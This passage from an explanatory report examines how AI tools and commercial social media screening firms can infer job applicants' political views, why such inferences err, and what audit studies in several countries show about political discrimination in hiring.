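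The employer could also act only on the most confident results. A stricter setting might flag 20% of the people who hold the view and 1% of those who don't. If 50 of 1,000 applicants held the view, this would produce about ten correct flags and ten wrong ones. Half the flags would now be right, but the employer would miss 40 of the 50 people it was looking for. Account matching involves the same trade-off. All these calculations assume that the posts belong to the applicant.

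### Sarcasm, quotation and old opinions

Some of the mistakes a model makes in inferring a person's views are close to random, and these matter less as the person writes more. Other mistakes are consistent, and more text doesn't remove them. If a system misses sarcasm, for example, a habitually sarcastic person will mislead it in the same way hundreds of times.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 models on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, some of them sarcastic. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time, and several could process 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But Haman removed ambiguous posts by keeping only those on which three of the strongest models agreed. Even without those, one small model that runs on ordinary computers was right about only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts. Haman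 cites work from 2025 in which people were also unreliable at recognizing sarcasm.

Political writing presents additional difficulties. *Automated stance detection in complex topics and small languages* (2024) examines Estonian news coverage of immigration. Both the human annotators and the classifier had trouble with sarcasm, remarks that require local knowledge, and dog-whistles, which are phrases that carry a coded meaning for some readers but seem innocent to others.

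A system that misses sarcasm will usually infer the opposite of what the writer believes. Suppose an applicant wrote, "Wonderful, another tax cut for yacht owners. That'll fix the school roof." A system that took this literally would record support for tax cuts, and it might do so with high confidence because the subject is plainly political. Such confident errors are a particular danger for the method that worked best in Lee and colleagues' tests. On Reddit, it relied on an average of 2.4 of a person's 21 non-political texts, so one misread joke could decide the result.

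Quotation causes a similar problem, since people who argue against a slogan often have to repeat it. A model given the whole conversation can usually infer what each person believes, but a screening system may store each person's comments separately. On its own, "Exactly, lock them all up" could be a sincere demand or a reply to a friend's joke about noisy neighbours. On a debating site, people sometimes argue for a side they don't support, for practice.

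Old posts can mislead a model even when it reads them correctly. An applicant may have argued for strict immigration limits at 19 and against them at 30. If the system ignores dates when it adds up the posts, the earlier view may outweigh the later one because students have more time to post. The political meaning of a clue can also change. Ten years ago, enthusiasm for Teslas mostly suggested an interest in electric cars or the environment. Elon Musk's political activity has since made it much harder to interpret, and a model could easily apply today's associations to an old post.

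A model's own political leanings may also bias its guesses. Sometimes there is no clear right answer. The five people who labelled the Canadian tweets agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why an inaccurate system can still do harm

An employer with plenty of applicants has little reason to give up a tool that is wrong about five in six of the people it flags, because the wrong flags do the employer little harm. In the example with the 5% view, rejecting everyone flagged would remove 230 people and leave 770. If the company has ten vacancies, it will probably fill them with good people, and it will never find out that it turned away 190 applicants by mistake.

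A tool that is far too inaccurate to be fair to any individual can still help a politically motivated employer keep out most of the people who hold a particular view. In the example with the 30% view, an employer who rejected all 380 flagged people would be left with 620, of whom only 60 hold the view. The share of people holding it would fall from 30% to just under 10%, even though more than a third of the flags were wrong.

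When many employers use the same system, its mistakes could do much more damage to the people it wrongly flags. Suppose a system wrongly flags one person in five. If ten employers used different systems with unrelated errors, an applicant's chance of being wrongly flagged by all ten would be about one in ten million. If all ten used the same system on the same posts, the chance would be close to one in five. Like the British bricklayers on the blacklist, an applicant flagged this way would be rejected repeatedly and have no way of knowing why.

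People may also change what they write because they fear being vetted, even if no one is vetting them. Michal Kosinski, who led the Facebook Likes research, warned in 2013 that the mere possibility of such predictions could deter people from using digital technologies. Avoiding politics would protect them only partly, since models can draw on what they write about religion, health or a favourite singer. If an applicant deleted everything, their views could still be guessed from a name and a photograph.

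## What commercial screening firms look for and how many employers use them

Some screening firms specialize in finding and reading applicants' posts, including Fama, a Los Angeles company started in 2015, and Ferretly, a Maryland company started in 2019. General background-check companies also sell the service. HireRight, for example, offers Fama's screening through a partnership. Most of the public information about how these checks work comes from the firms' websites, and outsiders have little way to confirm it.

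### The steps of a check

For a check on an applicant for a US job, the employer enters the applicant's name and email address, and Ferretly sends the applicant a disclosure and a form to authorize the check, according to Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening Software*. Fama also requires consent, according to its *Our Product*. Applicants can refuse, though many would presumably worry that they won't be hired if they do.

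The firm then looks for the applicant's accounts. Ferretly combines paid data sources, its own database of more than a billion profiles, searches of each platform and face comparisons. It scores how well each account it finds matches what it knows about the applicant, attaches the high-confidence matches automatically and leaves a person to accept or reject the others. This search typically takes about ten minutes, although Ferretly promises on its sales page to deliver the whole report in under five.

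Fama says in *Can Employers ChatGPT Social Media Screening?* that it requires at least three identifiers, such as an email address, a location and a work history, to match an account to an applicant. That should prevent most mix-ups between people who share a name, but it would be less effective against impersonators. Neither firm's description of its matching includes an error rate.

Next, software classifies the posts. Ferretly uses thirteen categories, including threats, profanity, drug mentions and images of weapons. It flags a post that scores above a confidence threshold in any category the client has switched on. Ferretly's *Threshold Confidence* describes the main classifiers as machine-learning models trained on millions of posts reviewed by people. Language models and human reviewers recheck some posts that fall below the threshold but contain suspicious words, such as slang for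 drugs. The research on political inference suggests that a language model could also do the main classification.

Someone should then check the flags, since software often misreads sarcasm and quotation. Ferretly's sales page says that human reviewers verify the findings before the client gets the report, while its *AI-Powered Social Media Screening* calls human review optional. The accounts differ because some clients have a Ferretly analyst to correct the results and the rest must do it themselves, according to Ferretly's *Redressing Posts*. Even the analysts don't check what a writer meant by a post that matched one of the client's own keywords, because Ferretly considers this subjective. At Checkr, a competitor, a trained analyst reviews every flagged report before the employer sees it, according to Checkr's *Social media screening, built into your background check*.

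Redaction removes information that employers cannot legally consider, such as an applicant's religion or race. Fama compares this to a firewall between the applicant's accounts and the person making the hiring decision. The comparison fails if the client's staff correct the flags, because they would presumably see the unredacted posts.

For US hiring, Ferretly also limits its analysis to seven years of posts and leaves out the applicant's age, personality scores and measures of sentiment, according to its *FCRA Settings*. Ferretly explains that applicants can't easily verify or dispute a score an algorithm inferred from their posts. Its US reports are therefore narrower than the political inference researchers have tested. They can show an employer what someone wrote about immigration, but Ferretly does not advertise guessing someone's political party from posts about football.

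The finished report groups the flagged posts by category, with screenshots and links. It also includes an AI-written summary of the topics and sentiment in the 30 most recent flagged posts, according to Ferretly's *AI Generated Flagged Posts Summary*. Ferretly does not list this summary among the features it removes for US hiring. If most of those 30 posts were about politics, the first page would give the employer a short account of the applicant's political opinions.

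Ferretly's prices start at $29 a person. At that rate, checking 1,000 applicants would cost $29,000, so most employers probably check only the few people they are about to hire. The research agents that built a profile for under $3 would be much better suited to filtering all applicants. Commercial checks also give applicants some protection that the bricklayers on the British blacklist lacked, because people can request the file a firm holds on them and dispute mistakes in it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, explains how to do this in *Fama Technologies*.

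### What the firms say about politics

Ferretly's statements about politics are hard to reconcile. Ferretly says on its sales page that its reports exclude "protected class information like race, religion, and political affiliation". But in *Surfacing Political Speech with Social Media Screening*, an article advertising the company's product, Ferretly vice president Frankos tells employers that they need to understand applicants' "visible stance" on matters such as elections and the Israel-Hamas war.

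Ferretly's *Behavioral Attributes* lists "Politics/Government" among the product's thirteen categories and defines it as content about politicians, policies or the political process, with abortion and immigration among the examples. A sample result on the company's home page shows a count of four such posts. Clients can switch off any category, according to Ferretly's *Select What to Flag*, but Ferretly does not include the politics category among the features it says it removes for US hiring.

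Ferretly may mean only that its reports never label anyone a Democrat or a Republican. That would be consistent with having a politics category, but it would protect applicants very little, because anyone who reads four of a person's posts about abortion can usually guess how that person votes.

In StateScoop's 2024 article *Social-media history check startup expands into screening election workers*, Ferretly's chief executive, Darrin Lipscomb, said that political action committees liked the product because it quickly showed whether volunteers agreed with them on key issues. According to the article, Ferretly can report an applicant's feelings about abortion. Lipscomb also said that a large London hedge fund had begun scanning new and existing employees' accounts for antisemitic remarks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

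Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening for Elections and Campaigns* recommends screening both campaign volunteers and poll workers, partly for what their accounts show about "political alignment", even though poll workers, unlike volunteers, serve voters of every party. In Government Technology's *Can AI Screening Tools Protect Campaigns Against Extremists*, Lipscomb described a narrower aim, weeding out "extremists on both ends".

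In *Social Media Screening*, another screening firm, CNet Technologies, advertises reports that flag "Politics/government risks" but doesn't define the phrase. Most of its other categories match Ferretly's, and it also allows up to 500 custom keywords, so it may be reselling Ferretly's product. By contrast, 3rd Degree Screening promises in *Social Media Checks* never to screen for political affiliation.

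Fama does more to separate its product from politics. It reports eight types of misconduct, such as threats, harassment and intolerance, none of them political. In its guide to these categories, Fama says that it generally doesn't flag "mainstream political beliefs" as intolerance or calls for gun control as violence. According to Rogers in *Social Media Screening*, Social Intelligence, a firm that Fama later bought, would similarly flag a political opinion only if the post also contained something like a threat or a racist statement.

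### How an ordinary category becomes political

Custom keywords, which both firms offer, are the easiest way to add politics to a check. Fama's *Keyword Groups* describes a legitimate use, in which a hospital checks whether a nurse has ever mentioned patients' private information online. But an employer can also search for a cause or a slogan, and Ferretly's *Keywords* gives "protest" as an example of a term a client might enter.

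Ferretly's clients can also mark each keyword as good, bad or neutral, and the mark applies regardless of how a post uses the word. If an employer marked "protest" as bad, "Proud to be at the protest today" and "That protest made me miss my train" would both be marked bad. Ferretly's analysts wouldn't correct the second one, since they don't check the intent behind keyword matches.

Political views can also enter screening less directly, through an employer's code of conduct. Fama's *From Company Handbook to Social Media Screening in Minutes* describes how its software can turn an employee handbook into screening criteria. A rule against threatening colleagues should cause no trouble, but if the handbook forbade "divisive statements", someone would have to decide which opinions count, since almost any firm opinion about abortion divides people. Managers will tend to notice the divisiveness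 of views they dislike. Fama says that it reports only serious misconduct, which should exclude most of these posts if its reviewers apply the standard consistently.

The standard categories involve similar judgements. Employers would disagree about whether a post saying that trans women should not compete in women's sport is intolerance or a mainstream political belief, and they would disagree in the same way about the slogan "From the river to the sea". Whether an applicant is flagged for either post depends on who decides what counts as mainstream.

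A category can also favour one political side without mentioning any opinion. Fama's violence category covers photographs of people with firearms, while posts in favour of gun control generally pass. American gun owners are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, so this category probably flags more Republicans, including people who only posted a picture from a hunting trip. Fama's cannabis category may flag more Democrats. An employer that switched on only one of these categories could unintentionally change the political mix of the people it flags.

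Fama has a category for good behaviour called "Community". Fama says that these results often include donations and volunteer work, and that clients can use them to learn which causes an applicant is passionate about. Some of this work, such as volunteering for a refugee charity or a gun-rights group, can suggest an applicant's politics in a way that volunteering at a food bank would not.

Ferretly leaves such decisions to its clients. Lipscomb argues in *Freedom of Speech and Social Media Checks* that organizations may act against applicants whose speech they think could damage their mission. His example is a police officer or teacher who posts racist remarks, which few people would defend. An employer could apply the same principle to an accountant who criticized a tax policy the company had lobbied for.

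### The Sullivan & Cromwell case

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, is the best-documented recent example of an employer using such checks to examine political activity. In 2024, after campus protests over the war in Gaza, the firm said it would review résumés for participation in "pro-terrorist groups and other similar activities". Applicants would have to list every campus organization they had been involved in. The firm would study their online presence and news reports, and have outside specialists run background checks, according to ABA Journal's *How Sullivan & Cromwell is scrutinizing potential new hires after campus protests*.

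The New York Times' *A Wall Street Law Firm Wants to Define Consequences of Anti-Israel Protests* reported that taking part in an anti-Israel protest, on campus or off, could disqualify an applicant to a Wall Street law firm. The firm was looking for explicit antisemitism and for slogans it considered "triggering" to Jews. It could also question people who had said nothing objectionable themselves but had joined a protest where others did. Joseph Shenker, one of the firm's leaders, said that protesters were responsible for the behaviour of those around them. Webster (2024), in *A big law giant is running background checks on job applicants*, relayed from the same reporting that the firm used the background-check company HireRight, and added that applicants who had attended a protest might have to explain whether they had tried to restrain others.

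Antisemitic abuse is misconduct rather than politics, and Shenker said the firm took the same view of hate speech against black, Hispanic or LGBTQ people. He denied that the firm was condemning protests against Israel in general. Judging applicants for what others in a crowd shouted is much closer to political vetting, because joining the protest may be all they did. As with the post about the tenants' rally, one test is whether the firm would also question someone who had attended an anti-abortion march where a few people shouted slurs.

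Gadeir Abbas, a lawyer at the Council on American-Islamic Relations, told Webster that the policy laid the foundations for future blacklists. Dylan Saba of Palestine Legal doubted that Sullivan & Cromwell could enforce it lawfully and thought it was mostly public relations. The policy's effect is unknown because the firm would not say whether it had dropped anyone. It is also unclear how much AI was involved. HireRight sells Fama's screening, but nobody has reported that Sullivan & Cromwell used it.

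Other law firms had already rejected students over the war. In 2023 Davis Polk withdrew offers from three students it believed had led demonstrations blaming Israel for the October 7 attack, and Winston & Strawn withdrew one from a student who had written something similar in a school newsletter. The students' actions were public enough that the firms hardly needed screening software to find them.

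Webster also cites a survey by the education site Intelligent, in which nearly 30% of more than 600 pro-Palestinian student activists said they had lost a job offer in the previous six months. About 70% said interviewers had asked about their involvement in demonstrations. The figure on interview questions is more informative, because applicants know what they were asked but often have to guess why they lost an offer. The survey covered only activists, so it shows little about applicants in general.

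### How many employers look

Articles about screening often say that 70% of employers check applicants' social media. *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the figure as "roughly 70% of employers now". The number appears to come from surveys that the Harris Poll ran for the job site CareerBuilder in 2017 and 2018. The 2017 survey covered more than 2,300 hiring managers and human resources (HR) professionals, according to CareerBuilder's *Number of Employers Using Social Media to Screen Candidates at All-Time High* (2017). The 2018 survey covered more than 1,000 and also found 70%, according to Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates' Social Media Profiles*. The figure is therefore at least eight years old and predates the language models that could now read applicants' social media for employers.

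A 2015 survey of HR professionals by the Society for Human Resource Management found a lower figure, 43%, which the sociologist Steve McDonald describes as the share of organizations that screened applicants through social media or search engines. Much of the gap between 43% and 70% is due to the surveys being done in different years. CareerBuilder's figure was 11% in 2006, 52% in 2015 and 60% in 2016, according to its *60% of employers are peeking into candidates' social media profiles*, so the two surveys were only nine points apart in 2015. CareerBuilder also surveyed hiring managers, who may look people up more casually than HR staff trained in employment law.

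Most of these searches have nothing to do with politics. A manager who opens a LinkedIn profile to confirm a degree counts towards the 70% of employers who research candidates online. CareerBuilder's *7 in 10 Employers Research Job Candidates Online* found that 61% of employers who researched applicants wanted information that supported their qualifications, while 24% were looking for reasons not to hire them.

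In the 2018 survey, 57% of the employers who looked had at some point found something that made them reject an applicant. That is about 40% of all the employers surveyed, but it covers rejections for any reason, including drunken photographs and insults to former employers. It also counts each employer only once, so it doesn't show how many applicants they rejected.

The screening firm Fama (2026) says that more than 3,600 companies use its service. Ferretly, another screening firm, claims more than 1,000 customers, some of whom use it to vet influencers or for investigations. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so only a tiny fraction buy from either company directly. But large employers matter more than that fraction suggests, and other employers may buy the same checks through companies like HireRight.

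Fama also says that 6.45% of its screenings in 2025 found signs of misconduct, a third more than the year before. Harassment and trolling made up 37.2% of the flagged behaviour and intolerance 23.9%. The rise may reflect worse behaviour or a change in Fama's clients, sources or software. The rate was 33.6% in media and entertainment, which suggests that it varies widely by type of client. Fama has no politics category, so the figures don't show how many of these people had posted about politics. Fama also doesn't say how many of the flags were correct.

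No survey has measured how many employers look for applicants' political views, or how many have rejected someone because of them. No one has published how many Ferretly clients leave its politics category on or add their own political keywords.

### Managers who ask a chatbot

A manager can get a report on an applicant without a screening firm by typing the applicant's name and employer into a general chatbot that searches the web and asking whether there is anything they should know. Many employers would have no rule against this. McDonald cites survey data, from before such chatbots existed, in which 59% of firms had no policy on using online information about applicants.

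Fama warns employers against this practice and has an obvious commercial interest in doing so, but some of its criticisms are sound. A chatbot may combine several people with the same name into one profile, show the manager an applicant's religion or health, and bring up posts from fifteen years ago. The applicant signs no consent form and has no file to request. Independent evidence supports part of this, since Alizadeh and colleagues found that one model gave political labels to people whose accounts it could not read.

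A manager who asks a chatbot for "red flags" about an applicant may not be thinking about politics, but the request doesn't define what counts as a red flag, so the answer might include a protest or an angry post about an election. The manager would then know something about the applicant's politics before the interview, even if they would never have searched for it. Fama offers no estimate of how many managers do this, and no survey has measured it. Employers may not know either, because a manager can run the search on a personal phone and leave no record in the hiring file.

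## How employers treat applicants whose politics they know

Some employers who learn an applicant's politics will ignore them, and others will reject the applicant. Asking employers which they do is unreliable because few would admit to rejecting someone over politics, and applicants rarely learn why they heard nothing back. Researchers have therefore tested employers by sending them applications from invented people.

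### How an audit study works

In an audit study, researchers answer real job advertisements with fictitious applications that differ in one feature, such as the applicant's race or party, and compare the replies. They usually count callbacks, which are positive replies such as an invitation to interview.

Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, report an audit of hiring discrimination by race and sex. In 2016 and 2017 they sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements, four to each. A computer program chose each applicant's name, degree subject, grades and internships at random, so "Darius Jackson" was as likely as "Jack Schwartz" to have a good internship. Over thousands of applications, a consistent difference in callbacks could therefore only come from the name. About 15% of the applications got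 a callback.

Employers who notice that applications are fake may behave better than usual, which would hide some discrimination. Braun and colleagues spaced the four applications over several days and gave each applicant a different university.

Chance is a bigger problem, because most applications get no reply whatever is in them. A common rule of thumb for the number of applications needed of each kind is

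n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual callback rate and d is the difference the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. With a callback rate of 15%, they need about 800 applications of each kind to detect a difference of five percentage points, and about 5,100 to detect a difference of two. Sending several applications to the same employer brings these numbers down somewhat.

For the same reason, an audit can show how employers behave on average but usually can't show that a particular employer discriminated. Comparing companies requires far more data. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) uses an experiment in which researchers sent roughly 84,000 applications to large US companies, sampling up to 125 vacancies at each and aiming to send eight applications per vacancy.

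Audits also measure callbacks rather than job offers. A callback gap can overstate the harm, because an applicant who misses an interview might not have been offered the job anyway. It can also understate the harm, because employers may discriminate again later, and Braun and colleagues cite research that found larger racial gaps in job offers than in callbacks. A callback gap also doesn't show the employer's motive. An employer might dislike the applicant's party, think its supporters are bad workers, or worry about what customers will say.

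### Penalties and favours

Suppose employers in a Republican town call back 20% of Republican applicants and 15% of Democrats. Interpreting this gap requires knowing how often they call back applicants who show no politics. If that rate is 20%, employers are penalizing Democrats. If it is 15%, they are favouring Republicans. If it is 25%, they are penalizing anyone who shows any politics, and Democrats more than Republicans.

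Applicants who keep quiet about politics can avoid being penalised for showing their politics at all or for supporting the other side. But they can still lose an interview through favouritism, if the employer prefers someone who has shown that they share its politics. Researchers can't distinguish penalties from favouritism by comparing only left-wing and right-wing applicants, so they also need to include a neutral applicant.

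### The American field experiment

Karen Gift and Thomas Gift ran the best-known audit of political discrimination in 2012 and published it in 2015. They sent 1,200 résumés to 400 job listings in conservative Collin County, Texas, and liberal Alameda County, California. Each listing received three résumés. One mentioned work on John McCain's presidential campaign, another mentioned work on Barack Obama's, and the third mentioned work at a trade organization. *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Polarization Research Lab's summary of the study, gives the callback rates.

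| County | Local majority party | No party | Local minority party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin (Republican) | 19.7% | 17.1% | 14.1% |
| Alameda (Democratic) | 10.1% | 9.6% | 7.7% |

When Gift and Gift combined the counties, applicants from the local minority party did significantly worse than neutral ones. Applicants from the majority party did slightly better than neutral ones in both counties, but the combined difference was not significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that employers penalise the other side than that they favour their own.

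This result rests on a small number of callbacks. Averaged over the two counties, about 13.4% of neutral applicants and 10.9% of minority-party applicants got a callback, a difference of about ten callbacks with around 400 résumés of each kind. Gift and Gift gained some precision by sending all three résumés to the same employers. But they also used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction, so weaker evidence counts as significant. All the applicants were college-educated men with names that most Americans would take for white, and both counties were fairly urban.

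In one respect the study probably understates how partisan recruiters are, because Gift and Gift knew how each county voted but not how each recruiter did. Suppose 70% of recruiters belong to the local majority party and 30% to the other, and all of them penalize applicants from the opposing party equally. A minority-party applicant then meets a hostile recruiter 70% of the time and a majority-party applicant 30% of the time, so the gap between them is only 40% of the penalty that a hostile recruiter imposes. Gift and Gift found an average gap of four points, which would imply a penalty of ten. A partisan employer who knew an applicant's politics could therefore discriminate much more than the county averages suggest.

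### Sweden and China

Most countries have more than two important parties, which makes a recruiter less likely to share a given applicant's party. For *Political discrimination in hiring* (2026), Sinclair and Granberg sent 11,461 fictitious applications to Swedish employers after the country's 2022 general election. Listing a political affiliation lowered the chance of a positive reply by about two percentage points. The penalty was similar for the left-wing and right-wing blocs, which suggests that many employers prefer applicants who keep politics off their applications.

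Among the right-wing parties, the penalty came mainly from affiliation with the populist Sweden Democrats and varied with how local people voted. Sinclair and Granberg found the penalty in cities but no evidence of it in rural municipalities. Arab men did better when they listed an affiliation. Employers may have taken party membership as a sign that the applicant was well integrated, though the callbacks alone can't confirm this.

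If half of the applications listed a party and employers replied positively to about a third of them, chance alone would often produce gaps of up to about 1.7 points. The overall penalty of two points is only slightly larger than that, so it would be fairly certain, and the results for smaller groups, such as Arab men, would be less certain.

Pan and Zhang (2022), in *Does ideology influence hiring in China?*, studied a larger sample in a very different political setting. Between November 2016 and February 2017 they sent three résumés to each of 6,407 vacancies for recent graduates. One applicant had belonged to a study group on "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" and wrote that this was the only way China could develop. Another had studied Western political philosophy and wrote that Western-style democracy could help China. The third had been in a comic book club.

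Employers called back 19.7% of the comic book fans (the neutral group), 19.5% of the supporters of Party ideology and 18.0% of the supporters of Western democracy. Supporting Party ideology therefore didn't help applicants, but supporting Western democracy lowered their callback rate by 1.7 points, or about 9% of the neutral rate. The standard error of 0.7 points gives a range of about 0.3 to 3.1 points for this penalty. Comparing applicants within each vacancy narrows the range to between 0.9 and 2.5 points.

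Pan and Zhang then showed the same kinds of résumé to 506 Chinese hiring managers and asked them to explain their choices. Managers who rejected the democrat worried that the government might penalize or investigate a company that hired such people. None said they had rejected the applicant because they or their bosses disagreed with those views. Some managers thought an open-minded graduate would be good for the business. One said of the loyal applicant that agreeing with the government was fine but "frankly speaking it has little value for our firm".

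Managers might not have been frank about their own dislikes, but the pattern across industries fits what they said. Companies in innovative industries that the government had made a priority, such as artificial intelligence, penalized the democrat by 3.5 points, compared with 0.8 points at all other companies. Companies in other innovative industries showed no penalty. Pan and Zhang's plan for the study listed the comparison by industry as exploratory, and they chose these groups only after seeing a first set of results. Still, the pattern shows how an employer with no political preferences could vet applicants to please somebody more powerful. A defence contractor or a university that relied on public money could face similar pressure in a democracy.

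### Dislike and beliefs about competence

Good evidence that the other party's supporters work just as well might change the mind of an employer who thinks they do worse work, but it would do less to persuade one who just doesn't want them around. In *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*, Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024) tried to separate these motives by having 1,088 American Democrats and Republicans bet money on workers.

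The workers had already done the job, typing out grocery receipts. Each participant acted as an employer, saw a worker's age, sex, race, education and party, and named the highest wage they would pay out of 100 cents. The computer then drew a random market wage. If it was no higher than the participant's limit, the participant "hired" the worker, paid the market wage and received a bonus that depended on how well the worker had done.

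Under this method, participants do best by naming the amount they expect a worker to earn them. Suppose a participant expects a worker to get 70% of the items right, which would earn her 70 cents. If she names a limit of 60 cents out of spite and the market wage turns out to be 65, she misses a profit of five cents. If she names 80 and the market wage is 75, she expects to lose five cents. Someone who names less for a worker from the other party therefore either expects worse work or is willing to lose money over a prejudice.

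Participants offered workers from the other party 7.5% less than workers from their own. For comparison, they offered workers with a college degree 9.6% more. They offered independents 2.5% less than workers from their own party, so most of the gap was a penalty for the other party and the rest was favour for their own. But "independent" is itself a political label, so an independent isn't quite the same as someone who shows no politics.

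To test whether participants wanted to help or hurt workers because of their party, Abel and colleagues truthfully told half of them that the worker would receive the wage. Participants who wanted to deprive the other party's supporters of money should then have offered them even less, but the penalty hardly changed. Beliefs about competence mattered much more. Members of each party expected the other party's workers to be about seven points less accurate. The Republican workers actually did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who expected no difference between the parties still offered the other side 3.5% less, while the fifth of participants with the most partisan expectations offered over 20% less.

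Dislike also mattered. People who felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other imposed larger penalties, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about the workers' competence. Dislike may also cause those beliefs, since people readily think badly of the work of people they dislike. The experiment left out an important kind of dislike, that of working alongside a political opponent, because participants didn't have to share an office with the workers they hired.

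In *Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström asked 973 employed Americans to judge applicants whose politics differed from their own. Disagreement had a small effect on how competent the applicant seemed and a moderate effect on hiring judgements. It had a large effect on how warm the applicant seemed and on whether people wanted to cooperate or socialize with them. A typical job involves both doing the work and getting on with colleagues, so employers are probably influenced both by doubts about competence and by reluctance to work with someone they disagree with. Better evidence of competence, such as a skills test, would address only the first.

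The penalty in Abel and colleagues' experiment also varied widely between participants. The 38% who said they had paid particular attention to politics offered the other side 17% less, and the rest offered under 3% less. If recruiters vary as much, most applicants will lose little by showing their politics to any one recruiter, but a few will meet one who cares a great deal about politics.

Only cents were at stake, and most participants were not professional recruiters, though those who had hired people in real life imposed a similar penalty of 6.5%. A more serious limitation is that participants knew only a few facts about each worker. Party would presumably matter less to employers who also had a full résumé and an interview to consider.

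### Recruiters in Belgium and Germany

For *How Do Recruiters Assess Applicants Who Express a Political Engagement?* (2024), Moens, De Pessemier and Baert gave 250 professional recruiters in Flanders five fictitious résumés each. Half of the résumés listed no activity outside work, a quarter listed a role such as treasurer of a neighbourhood committee, and a quarter listed the same kind of role in the local branch of one of seven political parties.

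Recruiters thought the political applicants were less open-minded and less empathetic than applicants with no outside activity, but also less emotionally sensitive. On average, political activity did not significantly affect whether recruiters would hire an applicant. The effect was more negative for jobs that require higher education.

The effect varied by party, which the average does not show. Applicants from the Greens scored about 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale of hireability than applicants with no outside activity. Recruiters rated their chance of hiring applicants from the far-right Vlaams Belang 0.9 points lower, but were not significantly less willing to interview them. If recruiters behave this way in practice, an audit that counts callbacks would miss some of the discrimination. But each party appeared on only about 45 of the 1,250 résumés, and with so many parties and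 ratings, some apparent effects will be due to chance.

Moens and colleagues found no sign that recruiters preferred applicants from their own party, and they contrast this with the American results. The evidence for this contrast is weak because only about one political résumé in seven would have matched the recruiter's favourite party. With only around 40 matches in the whole study, a moderate preference could easily have gone unnoticed.

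Employers who look up an applicant often start with LinkedIn. *Differences in Hireability Ratings Based on Political Orientation, Gender, and Ethnicity* (Vesper, König and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany in which participants saw a LinkedIn profile and acted as recruiters for a project manager job. The applicant was affiliated with either the Greens or the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). In the first experiment, with 331 participants, Green applicants scored 3.98 out of 5 for hireability and AfD applicants scored 2.26. In the second, with 208 participants, the gap was also more than a point.

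In the second experiment, participants expected the AfD applicants to do the job nearly as well as the Green applicants, rating their expected performance at about 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the Greens. As in the American study of warmth, participants mostly objected to something other than ability.

There was no neutral profile, so the gap could be a penalty for the AfD, a bonus for the Greens or both, though the Belgian results suggest both. Participants gave higher ratings when they agreed with the applicant's party, but a strong preference for the Greens remained after Vesper and colleagues accounted for this.

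The right-wing penalties in Sweden, Belgium and Germany fell mainly on supporters of a single far-right or populist party in each country, so these European studies do not show that employers discriminate against conservatives in general. Some recruiters may be worried about conduct, expecting such a person to mistreat immigrant colleagues, but party membership alone is poor evidence of that. None of these results shows how a recruiter would treat a supporter of an ordinary centre-right party, and in Belgium the Christian democrats and liberals generally fared much like applicants with no politics.

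### Politics compared with race

A given gap in percentage points is proportionally larger when fewer applicants normally get a callback. If the callback rate falls two points from 50% to 48%, applicants lose one callback in 25, but if it falls two points from 10% to 8%, they lose one in five.

In Braun and colleagues' audit, white men got callbacks for 14.9% of their applications, about 1.9 percentage points more than other applicants, who had to send about 15% more applications to get the same number of callbacks. The other applicants included white women, so the gap is not purely racial. Black men's callback rate was 1.7 points lower than white men's in office and administrative jobs and 5.1 points lower in management jobs, where they had to send about seven applications for every five a white man sent to get the same number of callbacks.

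Stockholm University's *Discrimination* describes research in Sweden in which applicants with foreign-sounding names had a callback rate almost 15 percentage points lower than those with Swedish names. They needed 15 applications to get as many callbacks as the others got from ten. These figures imply callback rates of roughly 30% for foreign-sounding names and 45% for Swedish ones. If the employers in Sinclair and Granberg's study replied about as often, the study's two-point penalty would mean between 4% and 7% fewer callbacks.

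| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Relative loss of callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Local minority party and no party, US | 2.5 | 18% |
| Local minority and majority parties, US | 4.0 | 27% |
| Support for Western democracy and no politics, China | 1.7 | 9% |
| Any party and no party, Sweden | about 2 | perhaps 4–7% |
| Everyone else and white men, US | about 1.9 | 13% |
| Black and white men in US management jobs | 5.1 | about 28% |
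| Foreign and Swedish names, Sweden | almost 15 | 33% |

The two American estimates for politics look as large as those for race, but they come from a study with about a thirtieth as many applications, so they are much less certain. In Sweden, where both experiments are larger, applicants with a foreign name lost around seven times as many points as those with a party affiliation. The available evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that employers discriminate more by politics than by race.

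Experiments that ask people to rate applicants may exaggerate how much politics matters relative to race. Participants in Abel and colleagues' study penalized workers from the other party but offered Black and white workers about the same. In Germany, the applicant's party changed the ratings a great deal, but whether he was named Lukas Schneider or Mohammed Yilmaz made no significant difference. Yet Vesper and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which ethnic minorities got 29% fewer positive replies. People who know that researchers are watching may hide a racial preference but feel no need to hide a political one.

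Applicants can also leave politics off a résumé, whereas nearly all of them have to give a name. Moens and colleagues report that the Flemish public employment agency advises jobseekers to leave politics out and to adjust their privacy settings if they post about it. This advice would be much less useful if vetting were cheap.

### Volunteered and discovered politics

In all three field experiments, the applicants announced their politics. Very few such experiments exist. Moens and colleagues cite a review of hiring audits from 2005 to 2020 that included 143 studies on race, ethnicity or national origin, 72 on gender and only one, by Gift and Gift, on politics.

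Employers might react less strongly to politics they discover themselves. Someone who puts a party on a résumé may seem likely to argue about politics at work, or to have poor judgement about what belongs in an application. Those impressions could account for much of the Swedish penalty, and they wouldn't apply to someone whose party registration an employer found in a voter file. Campaign staff and local party officers are also more committed than most voters.

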